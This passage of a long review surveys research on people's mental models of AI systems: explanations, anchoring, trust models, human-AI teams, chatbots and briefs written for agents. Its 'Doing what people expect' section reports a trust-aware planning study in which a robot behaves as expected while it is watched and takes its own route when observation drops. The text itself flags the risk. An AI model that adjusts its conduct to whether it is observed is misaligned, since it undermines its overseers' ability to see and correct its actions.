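After studying explanations of the AI's actions, players understood it better, scored higher and were better at choosing when to use it. Some moved their marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left corner so that the fault wouldn't occur. The researchers found no evidence that players improved significantly without the explanations.

Differences between the two studies probably explain their different results. The planted fault had a simple, consistent error boundary, the kind Marvin's players found easiest to learn, and the explanations pointed to the conditions that triggered it. An experimenter also took players through the explanations and had them read each one aloud. The online workers who judged 50 beer reviews had no such help, and the AI's errors followed no simple rule that an explanation could have revealed.

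Druce and colleagues had found that some systems have nothing useful to explain. They first worked with an AI that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly, but their explanations of its moves made no sense. When they removed some enemies or coloured in part of the board beforehand, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general strategy. The researchers compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script calls for it and has no idea what to do if the scene changes. The only accurate conceptual model of it would have been a very long list of situations and moves.

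Players' existing beliefs also limited how much good explanations helped. The StarCraft players were used to commercial games, in which computer-controlled characters rarely fail badly, and some gave up on the AI after a few failures. Others understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many gave the AI human motives, such as fear of the big enemies, when it was attacking whatever was nearest.

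Later research has not settled when explanations help. The review by Raees and Papangelis found results in both directions. In a 2026 experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations meant to improve reliance can also lead users to follow bad advice.

### First impressions

People may also give too much weight to what an AI does first, an example of what psychologists call anchoring. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Participants used an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as washing a carrot. They all checked the same rules, but some began with rules the tool handled well and others with rules it handled badly. Some in each group also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

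People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated the tool and relied more on themselves. But those who saw its strengths first ended up with a more accurate picture of what it could do.

This result seems to conflict with the expectation that a better mental model produces better reliance, but it makes more sense given which aspects of the tool people understood better. According to Nourani and colleagues, a good first impression improved people's understanding of the tool's strengths. To avoid errors, they needed to know its weaknesses, and in this task a general suspicion of the tool helped them more than a good knowledge of its strengths. With a more reliable tool, the same suspicion might have caused more errors than it prevented.

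People also have expectations before they use an AI. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how well they and a partner had done. The partner was either another person or an AI (an early language model). People who never learned the true scores rated an AI partner 3.0 points above themselves on average and a human partner only 0.8 points above. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less across subjects, such as art history and mathematics, than another person's.

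Feedback corrected much of this. Participants who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then more slowly. But even after 16 sets, they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. AuPair's listeners had no comparable feedback on their understanding, which may be why five days of use made them more confident but no better informed.

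Since feedback is often slow or missing outside experiments, a developer might tell users where the AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed giving people "behavior descriptions", which state how well the AI performs on particular groups of cases. A doctor could then read about the AI's errors on the elderly patients instead of having to discover them case by case. Developers would first have to find the group, and they would have to revise the descriptions after every update that moved the error boundary.

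*Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) criticizes research on AI advice for usually treating people as static recipients of recommendations, although using AI changes how they think. This criticism applies more to the explanation studies than to the Marvin experiments, which followed players' learning from round to round. Few studies built directly on the Marvin experiments. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) again compared different patterns of AI error and noted that little earlier research had done so. By then many people were getting advice from chatbots, whose answers can mix correct and incorrect statements, so a single T or F for each question no longer describes what a user needs to know.

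## Shared mental models in teams of people and AI

Players in the Marvin experiments learned where the AI failed, but the AI did not learn about the players. Norman's scheme also doesn't require the machine to have a model of its users. People on a team, however, form expectations of one another. In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse, who were studying how to train teams, proposed that a team performs better when its members have similar mental models, which they called a shared mental model, because each member can then predict what the others will do and need.

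*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original proposal gave each team member up to four mental models. A copilot, for example, might have a task model (how to land the plane and what could go wrong), an equipment model (how the autopilot behaves), a team model (this captain goes quiet under pressure) and a team interaction model (who makes which decision, and when). Later researchers often reduce these to two, one of the task and one of the team.

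### Measuring what a team shares

Researchers usually measure a shared model by asking each member the same questions, or by having each one map how the main concepts in the job are connected. Similarity is the proportion of answers or connections that two members have in common, and accuracy is the proportion that match the correct answers or an expert's responses. The psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues, who set out several such measures in 2000, warned that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong".

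Two invented pairs, each answering ten questions, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Pair | Same answer from both | Average number right | Questions at least one member gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give identical answers, half of them wrong | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Each get two wrong, but different ones | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The first pair will rarely surprise each other, and that is enough when they only need to follow the same convention, such as walking on the left side of a corridor. The second pair will coordinate less smoothly, but between them they know everything on the test.

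In human teams, both the similarity and the accuracy of members' mental models seem to matter. In a 2006 field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein found that teams performed better when their members had similar models of the task and of the teamwork, and also when those models were accurate. Other researchers found similar results in simulated air combat and business games, though at least one study found only a marginal effect of accuracy. These findings are mostly correlations, and good communication may lead to both similar models and better performance. In the business games, teams that argued over their differences tended to develop more similar models, whereas building on one another's ideas had no significant effect.

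### What the machine must know about the person

Andrews and colleagues point out that almost any AI has something that serves as a task model, because its developers built it for a task. It usually has no team model and infers nothing about the people using it. To act as a teammate, it would have to estimate what a person knows, is trying to do and will probably do next, and how much more work they can take on.

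Researchers have worked on each of these separately. Fan and Yen estimated people's workload from their performance on a simple side task, so that a program could choose a good moment to pass on information. Other programs use rules about what a person could have seen. If Alice watches Bob put money in his pocket, for example, the program infers that she knows he has it. A third method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the goal that would best explain a person's actions. Andrews and colleagues found that most such systems treat people as interchangeable and assume that they reason logically and lack only information. Norman's calculator users would not fit that description, because they pressed CLEAR several times out of habit.

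The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) applies the four original models to AI teammates. Knowledge of how the AI works belongs to the equipment model, and knowledge of what it is good at belongs to the team model. This division is close to the distinction between structural and functional models. The AI is therefore both equipment and a teammate, and people may understand it well in one role but poorly in the other.

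An AI also often can't adapt to a person as another person could, because developers have fixed its vocabulary, the order in which it takes turns or the commands it accepts. The person's expectations about these are either right or wrong. Andrews and colleagues conclude that accuracy then matters more than similarity, so much of the teamwork again fits Norman's one-way scheme.

The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming, whose members included John Lee and William Rouse, saw value in treating a person and an AI as a team. But it did not expect such teams to outperform a person or an AI working alone unless people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. It also found that researchers lacked models that could predict how well a proposed team would work, and good measures of how teams handle changing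 roles and how their members depend on one another.

### Experiments with AI teammates

In a 2018 experiment, Hanna and Richards measured shared mental models, trust and performance as people worked with an animated character that communicated through words and gestures. According to Andrews and colleagues, people who reported a better shared understanding with the character trusted it more. The link was slightly stronger for understanding of the task than of the teamwork. People who trusted the character more were also more committed to the task, and more committed people performed better.

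The theory predicts this pattern, but the participants rated the shared understanding themselves. Nobody checked whether a person and the character would have given the same answers about the task. The experiment may show only that people trust an agent when they feel, rightly or wrongly, that they understand it.

*AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, found that teams of people and AI generally had weaker shared models, less trust and poorer performance than teams of people alone. McNeese and colleagues compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency. The all-AI teams performed best and the mixed teams worst. The mixed teams also had weaker shared models than the all-human teams. Demir and colleagues found that members of mixed teams operating simulated drones volunteered less information and asked for less. A teammate like Norman's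 talkative first officer, who volunteers information, would have helped with the first problem.

Some of the trouble may come from what people believe about AI. Musick and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in all-human teams or in teams that supposedly included an AI. Those in the second group said the AI had made it harder to develop a shared understanding, but all their teammates were in fact people. Although the interviews cannot show how large this effect is, they suggest that someone's mental model of "an AI" can interfere with teamwork even when the team has no AI in it.

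Schmutz and colleagues found no study that quantitatively linked the quality of shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance. They evidently did not count Hanna and Richards's self-ratings. They also thought many of the AI "teammates" in experiments were really tools, so the poor results may be weak evidence about more capable agents.

### Trust as a calculation

Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, gave the relationship between mental models and trust a mathematical form. They assume that a person is unsure how a robot works and considers several possible models of it, each with some probability. The person also has a standard for the job, such as making coffee within a certain time. Trust rises with the probability, in the person's eyes, that the robot will meet that standard:

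P(success) = Σ P(success | model) × P(model)

The sum runs over all the models the person considers possible. In the paper's example, an office robot has to make coffee, but the coffee powder is on a high shelf. A supervisor thinks that four models of the robot are equally likely. The chances of success here are invented:

| What the robot may be able to do | Probability of this model | Chance of coffee in time if it is true |
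|---|---|---|
| Reach the shelf | 25% | 90% |
| Not get any coffee | 25% | 0% |
| Reach the shelf with a special device | 25% | 60% |
| Fetch coffee from another room | 25% | 20% |

Overall, the supervisor gives the robot a 42.5% chance of success. Suppose success earns 10 points, failure loses 20 and making the coffee oneself loses 5. Relying on the robot is then worth 0.425 × 10 − 0.575 × 20 = −7.25 points, which is worse than −5, so the supervisor makes the coffee. If the supervisor learns that the robot has the device, the estimate rises to 60% and the value of relying on the robot rises to −2, so the supervisor leaves the coffee to the robot. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the person's estimate matches the robot's real chance of success, as it does here once the supervisor knows about the device.

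A supervisor who wrongly believed that the robot could reach the shelf unaided would estimate a 90% chance of success and would also rely on it. The mistake would make no difference here, because relying on the robot is worthwhile at any estimate above 50%. If failure cost 60 points instead of 20, however, the threshold would be about 79%, and only the mistaken supervisor would rely on the robot. So the harm from a wrong mental model depends on the stakes as well as the size of the error.

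The theory assumes that trust follows from beliefs, so it leaves out feelings such as the boiler worker's unease. Zahedi and colleagues tested part of it by describing robots to 42 people and then ruling out some of the possibilities. Of the 21 people given encouraging information, 20 reported more trust, and 17 of the 21 given discouraging information reported less. The average fall in the second group was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the questionnaire counted predictability as part of trust, and a robot that is certain to fail is easy to predict. The researchers also seem to have compared the before and after ratings as if they came from different people, which usually makes a change harder to detect.

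### Doing what people expect

A robot may find a better way to do a job than the one its supervisor expects. If the robot uses it, a supervisor who is watching may think something has gone wrong and stop the robot. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, describe how a robot could choose between what the supervisor expects and what is most efficient, depending on how much the supervisor trusts it.

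One example is a Mars rover that can carry soil, rock and metal at the same time. The astronaut supervising it doesn't know this, so expects it to follow a longer plan than it needs. The astronaut's trust has four levels, and they watch the rover less at each higher level. Trust rises by one level after the rover follows the expected plan, or after it finishes the shorter plan unwatched. If the astronaut sees the rover following the shorter plan, they stop it and trust falls by one level.

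The table uses the paper's probabilities that someone is watching, but the costs are invented. The expected plan costs 20. The efficient plan costs 10 if nobody is watching and 40 if the astronaut stops it.

| Level of trust | Chance that the astronaut watches | Expected plan | Efficient plan, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 20 | 40.0 |
| Second | 74% | 20 | 32.2 |
| Third | 49% | 20 | 24.7 |
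| Highest | 24% | 20 | 17.2 |

The rover should therefore do what the astronaut expects until it reaches the highest level of trust, then switch to the efficient plan. Whenever the astronaut catches it deviating, it must follow the expected plan once to regain trust. Including those rounds, it uses about 17.7 units per task in the long run. The researchers' own calculation for the rover produced the same pattern of choices.

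They also tested the idea with 79 people, nearly all of them students in computer science and engineering. In each of ten rounds, participants either watched a simulated robot or earned extra points by labelling images. Their map differed from the robot's, so its best route looked wrong to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust ended at 0.74 for a robot that chose its route according to their trust, 0.55 for one that chose at random, and 0.39 for one that always took its best route. The trust-based robot was also more efficient for the team than one that always did what people expected. But the researchers excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, which probably removed some of the most trusting participants.

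This method increases reliance without necessarily improving understanding. If the rover never explains itself, the astronaut ends up trusting it because of how it used to do the job. That is safe only if the rover really does know better, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. They recognise the problem and suggest that a robot that might be wrong should consider the damage it could do unwatched, so that it doesn't try to earn complete trust. Their framework also allows the robot to explain its plan, which seems preferable when similar jobs recur because the astronaut could use the corrected model again.

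### Knowing who is better at what

Calculations like these depend on what the person could do without the machine. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue that someone who takes advice from an AI needs three mental models, one of the domain, one of how the AI processes information, and one of how their own abilities compare with the AI's.

In their example, an AI in a factory flags a sudden fall in temperature followed by a slow rise. An engineer understands what pattern the AI has detected and knows from experience that it probably means somebody opened a window in winter. She also knows that she judges this kind of case better than the AI does, so she dismisses the alert.

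The third model can change what people should do, even among people who understand the AI equally well. If an AI is right about 90% of daytime alerts and 70% of night-time ones, an engineer who is right 80% of the time should follow it during the day and overrule it at night. A colleague who is right only 60% of the time should follow it in both cases.

Holstein and Satzger suggest developing the first model by showing people the context of the data, the second by making the AI's reasoning visible, and the third by giving feedback on how well the person and the AI perform. They offer these as proposals for testing and report no experiment of their own.

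They also warn against letting people's models grow too much like the AI's, because people may then rely on it too much and lose the knowledge that made them useful. In the research on human teams, similarity helps mainly with coordination, but the engineer's job is to catch mistakes. She and the AI should agree about who does what, but she can catch its mistake about the window only because she knows something about the factory that it doesn't.

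### Whose model is it?

It is debatable whether a machine has anything like a mental model to share. Andrews and colleagues reply that it needs only to produce expectations about the task or its teammates that lead to useful action in advance. This definition suits measurement, since a researcher can compare a person's predictions with a machine's without settling what goes on inside either. But it is so broad that even the word suggestions on a phone might meet it. People expect more of a teammate than good predictions, including a commitment to tell the others when something important happens, which a machine could lack even if it predicted its partner perfectly.

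Even measuring the predictions is difficult. In 2022 Andrews and colleagues wrote that no study had yet taken measurements from both the human and AI members of a team, partly because an AI could not easily fill in a questionnaire or take part in an interview. Chatbots can now do both, but, as researchers have long found with people, their answers may not match their behaviour.

Schulz objects instead that developers decide what everyone's model contains. She argues that in Norman's scheme the expert constructs both the conceptual model of the machine and the model of the user's mental model, so the user's own view never has equal standing. This is somewhat unfair to Norman, who separated the user's mental model, M(t), from the expert's model of it, C(M(t)), because experts can be wrong about users. The objection applies better to AI teammates, which act on their model of the person. If developers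 have built in a mistaken idea of what an overworked nurse looks like, the AI may withhold information from a nurse who needs it.

Schulz's remedy starts from "algorithmic imaginaries", the media scholar Bucher's term for people's ideas about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. People act on these ideas, for example by rating a recommendation to try to change the next one. The system learns from what they do, and its new behaviour changes their ideas. Schulz wants a theory that gives users, developers and algorithms equal weight in this process, but leaves the details to later research.

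AuPair's listeners changed what the program played through their ratings and rules, so its developers did not decide everything. But the listeners could influence it only through the controls they had been given, and they couldn't see or correct everything it had inferred about their taste. An AI teammate could let people see and correct what it has inferred about them. For example, it could show a nurse that it has classed her as overworked and let her change the entry.

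## Chatbots and AI agents since 2022: what users believe, and whether teaching them helps

AuPair's listeners had settings for tempo and decade, whereas a chatbot's user can type any request in ordinary language into an empty box. The reply usually reads well whether or not it is true. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of program familiar to the general public, but few of its users have been taught how it works. Researchers have studied what such people believe about chatbots and what happens when someone explains one to them.

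### What Norman's scheme took for granted

Norman's account starts with a designer who understands the machine and must convey that understanding to the user. A language model, the program inside a chatbot, has no such designer. Its developers choose the structure of a neural network, the text it learns from and the training method. Training then sets billions of numbers, and nobody can fully explain from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. The design model is therefore incomplete, and nobody has the accurate and complete C(t) that Norman wanted in 1983.

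A chatbot also behaves less consistently than a refrigerator. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. If a chatbot gets a certain kind of question right 80% of the time, about half the people who try three such questions will see three right answers, and about one in ten will see at least two wrong ones. Users of the same system can therefore have good reason to believe different things about it.

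Developers also replace the model every few months, and what a careful user learned about the old one may then mislead them about the new one, as happened to Marvin's players after an incompatible update. *From Use to Oversight* concludes that it is hard to say what a "correct" mental model of such systems would be.

Unlike Norman's refrigerator, a chatbot has a system image that suggests a person, because it writes in the first person, apologises and gives reasons. According to Watson's (2026) peer review of their paper, Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that people bring two old mental models to language models and that both mislead them. One comes from machines that do the same thing every time, and the other from working with human colleagues.

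Norman's two gulfs may need a third. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Subramonyam and colleagues for a "gulf of envisioning". Unlike someone at a bath, who can see both taps, a chatbot user has to imagine a request with only a vague idea of what they want, little idea of what the tool can do and no way to foresee exactly what it will produce.

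Norman's account has a fair defence, because he asked only that a mental model let people predict what a device will do and recover when something goes wrong. A functional model can do that. A developer can tell people that a chatbot summarises meetings well but invents legal citations, and need not explain how it works internally. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not have a complete account of its behaviour either, because nobody can test every request, so users have to build much of their functional model from the answers they happen to see. Norman himself doubted in 1986 that anyone could supply a good model of a general-purpose system.

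### Machine, tool or companion

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to draw out people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the old division into functional and structural models no longer covered what researchers were looking for. Some researchers assumed that people understand an AI by analogy with something familiar, while others assumed that people understand it as a kind of person.

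Neither idea is really new. Kempton's informant Bill compared his thermostat to a gas pedal, which is an analogical model, and some of the StarCraft players thought an AI was afraid of big enemies, which is an anthropomorphic one. But a chatbot encourages people to think of it as a person far more than a thermostat does.

The review's findings partly reflect researchers' methods, because a study that asks people to compare an AI to something will find analogies. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of mental models. Some studies asked about one particular system and others about AI in general, so it is hard to combine their results to say what most users believe.

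In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short message can change such beliefs. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

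The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. It raised ratings of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but had no effect on bodily ones such as tiredness. Its viewers still mostly did not believe that a chatbot has feelings. They also trusted a chatbot's output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77), so thinking that a chatbot has more of a mind did not mean trusting what it writes.

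Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. One question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that diving there is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

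The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not change how often they followed Theta. Agreement with Theta's answers ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups. People noticed contradictions, agreeing with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was widest among those who had seen the machine video, who agreed with 87% and 57%.

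Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine video may have made people more vigilant. If so, the vigilance was not much use here, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones. Someone who rejected more of the inconsistent answers rejected correct answers along with wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error.

Beliefs about a chatbot's mind may matter more when people want company or advice than when they want a fact about diving. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) treats the belief that an AI acts independently and the belief that it can feel as separate influences on people's reactions. It suggests that designers could adjust how strongly a chatbot gives each impression.

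### Why a good explanation is a poor guide

A user who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They used the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer as a measure of its confidence. Each of 301 people saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations but without the probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

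They scored the judgements in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between how sure someone is and how often the answer is right. Discrimination is the chance that someone is surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. An invented reader of 40 answers illustrates the difference:

| How sure the reader is | Number of answers | Number right | Gap |
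|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 30 points |
| 50% | 10 | 4 (40%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25 points. Discrimination, counting ties as half, is about 0.58. If the reader learns to trust the answers less and says 60% and 40% instead, the calibration error falls to zero. Discrimination stays at 0.58, because the reader is no better at telling which answers are wrong. Lee and See draw a similar distinction between calibration and resolution.

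The real participants resembled this reader. Their discrimination was 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but this information was missing from their explanations. People were also far too confident on the multiple-choice questions.

People may be less overconfident in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on such a set. Current models also answer questions of this kind much more accurately. People's poor ability to tell good answers from bad is more worrying, because the choice of harder questions doesn't explain it.

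A second experiment varied the explanations' opening words ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and their length (long, short or no explanation). For GPT-3.5's answers, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. People adjusted their confidence to the wording, as they should. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

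The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence by analysing only the ratings where the two already matched. People's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so knowing when to doubt a chatbot helps only people who can then look the answer up, ask an expert or leave the question open.

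### From one answer to the next

People also judge a chatbot by its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 subjects and types of puzzle. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimates. More revisions followed a wrong answer than a right one.

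These inferences make sense for people, since someone who can do college physics can presumably do school arithmetic. But Llama 2, a language model of the time, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of footballers who swapped positions in one puzzle but lost track of them in another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues argued that a more capable model can therefore serve people worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A better one can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable kind, which people learn first. Suppose there are ten questions of each type. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. The same user sees the second model handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gets 20 right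 answers and ten wrong ones. If mistakes do no harm, the second model is twice as useful. If each mistake does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, the user gains nothing overall from the second model.

The evidence that this was happening with real models is weaker. The researchers trained a small language model on their survey to simulate people's beliefs, which they compared with the performance of eight models. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, but only narrowly, scoring 0.379 against a best of 0.392. All eight models are now obsolete, but the argument still holds for any model whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's, which researchers call a "jagged frontier".

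Anthis and colleagues expected people to dislike this jaggedness. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid what the chance was worth.

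| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but only six cents less, when the tool's record would have justified a drop of 20 cents. Part of the reason may be that they had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their ability to do it, or that they disliked the risk.

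Which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference to the bids. People who had seen it fail on easy ones bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. So the participants gave some weight to how often the tool failed, but apparently little to whether its failures made sense by human standards. The researchers suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. In this experiment they could, because the failures were all at one end of the difficulty range.

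### Explaining a writing assistant

If users have a patchy functional model, it seems reasonable to tell them more. Rismani and colleagues tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people in Montreal who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions for continuing the letter, and the writer could accept one, change it or ignore them all. The writer could also type instructions in a box, such as "use positive language".

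Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that contained the same material and also explained how the assistant worked. It described how a language model generated suggestions from the text so far and how the program filtered them before showing them. It also covered how participants' own words and instructions would change the results. In the terms of earlier research, the first group got a functional model and the second got both a functional and a structural one.

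The researchers then put a deliberate grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions the assistant made. They expected the people with the structural model to steer the assistant more actively, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

| Average result | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters its suggestions | 21% | 79% |
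| Suggestions accepted, per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The second group did understand the assistant better, but their finished letters contained more mistakes. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate. If the number of mistakes follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen letter from the second group would have more mistakes than one from the first group about 68% of the time. The letters were equally good in other respects. The two groups also used the assistant in much the same way, asking for about as many suggestions and writing about as much of the text themselves.

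Neither group accepted suggestions blindly. Ignoring mistakes would have left them with faulty suggestions 40% of the time, and both groups did much better than that. Everyone noticed that the assistant made mistakes, but the people who knew how it worked were somewhat less careful about keeping them out.

Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one possible reason. An explanation of how the assistant works may have made it seem competent, and several people in the second group linked the explanation to their confidence in using it. Alternatively, these people may have been thinking more about what a suggestion added to the letter and less about its spelling.

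The content of the lesson may also have mattered. The participants learned that the program filters its suggestions, so they could reasonably have concluded that it had already removed the bad ones. The published outline of the video does not mention the extra step that introduced mistakes. If the video left it out, the second group had a structural model that was accurate except for that missing step. Kieras and Bovair had found that knowing how a device works helps when it lets people infer what to do, but this explanation did not help people spot misspelt words.

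The result is tentative. With 24 people in each group, a few careless writers could have produced much of the difference. In a pilot with eight people, the effect was reversed, with 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group without the explanation being faulty, compared with 11% in the group with it. Eight people prove very little, but the reversal suggests how much results can vary between small samples.

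The videos differed in length as well as content. People who watched the nine-minute video may have been more tired, or less inclined to bother with details, than people who watched the four-minute one. A nine-minute video on an unrelated subject would have helped separate the effects of length and content.

Another problem is that two-thirds of the first group were native English speakers, compared with only 42% of the second. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). They don't report the same check for mistakes in the finished letters. They also used a one-sided test for those mistakes, which is odd because the result contradicted their prediction, but a two-sided test would still give a p-value of about 0.025.

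The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explaining an AI system makes people less careful with it. It is better evidence against the assumption that an explanation will make them more careful, since the people who received one showed no sign of greater care on any measure of control or accuracy. Chen and colleagues' machine video, which also explained how language models produce text, did make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Readers can see a contradiction, and knowing how the models generate text makes it less surprising. An explanation's usefulness may depend on whether it draws attention to a fault people can recognise.

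Rismani and colleagues recommend that designers of writing tools put less effort into explaining how the system works and more into features that show how good a suggestion is or prompt the writer to reconsider it. Being able to ask for suggestions when they wanted them and reject the ones they disliked gave participants a sense of control, equally in both groups.

### Writing a brief for an agent

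A person who accepts a faulty sentence can still delete it before sending a letter. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or computer files, and may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Its user can't learn by trying a request, seeing the answer and adjusting, so they have to predict what the agent will do and write their instructions accordingly.

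These instructions reveal a good deal about the user's mental model. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own company to think of a project that would take a few months and write two briefs, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI agent. The participants had 20 minutes for each brief. All 16 were experienced users of coding agents or AI research tools. Their projects included a musical instrument controlled by gestures, a review of research on disability and the renovation of a house.

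Briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for briefs to a colleague. When writing to a colleague, people described the goal and why it mattered, suggested some directions and asked questions. Petridis and colleagues compare this to handing someone a compass. The briefs for the AI prescribed the work in more detail, with lists of what to produce, which sources to use and when to stop and report.

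Participants thought the AI would follow the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. One software engineer worried that an agent told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple. Another participant expected an agent to "steamroll right ahead" when it was unsure. To prevent this, participants wrote compulsory pauses into their instructions. The brief for the disability review told the agent to wait for approval of its search criteria before searching. Some participants also wanted the pauses so they could keep up with the agent.

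This control created a new problem. One designer ordered an agent to report every day on what it had learned and what it would do next, then felt the need to add that it was otherwise free to explore. Nobody wrote this to a human colleague, because nobody thought a colleague needed permission to explore.

Adding an extra paragraph to an agent's brief is a small precaution against a mistake the writer can't rule out, much like the extra presses of CLEAR by Norman's calculator users. But the extra presses never made a calculator less useful, while an agent that has been told exactly what to do may not offer a better idea it would otherwise have found.

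No agent carried out these briefs, so the study doesn't show whether the participants were right. They were unusually experienced users at one technology company, describing 2025 models that companies have since replaced. People who think of a chatbot as a companion might write something closer to the human version. Users who always spell out a task's purpose would also see few signs that an agent could infer it.

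Participants were glad not to have to motivate an AI or look after its feelings, as they would with a human colleague, but they wanted it to question an unclear goal before starting work. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent should first produce a rough draft of the result, then make a quick test run through the whole job, and later check in when it reaches a milestone or finds an ambiguity. These proposals for better feedback resemble Norman's wish for an autopilot that talks to its crew, but nobody in the study tried them out.

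### What an agent can reach

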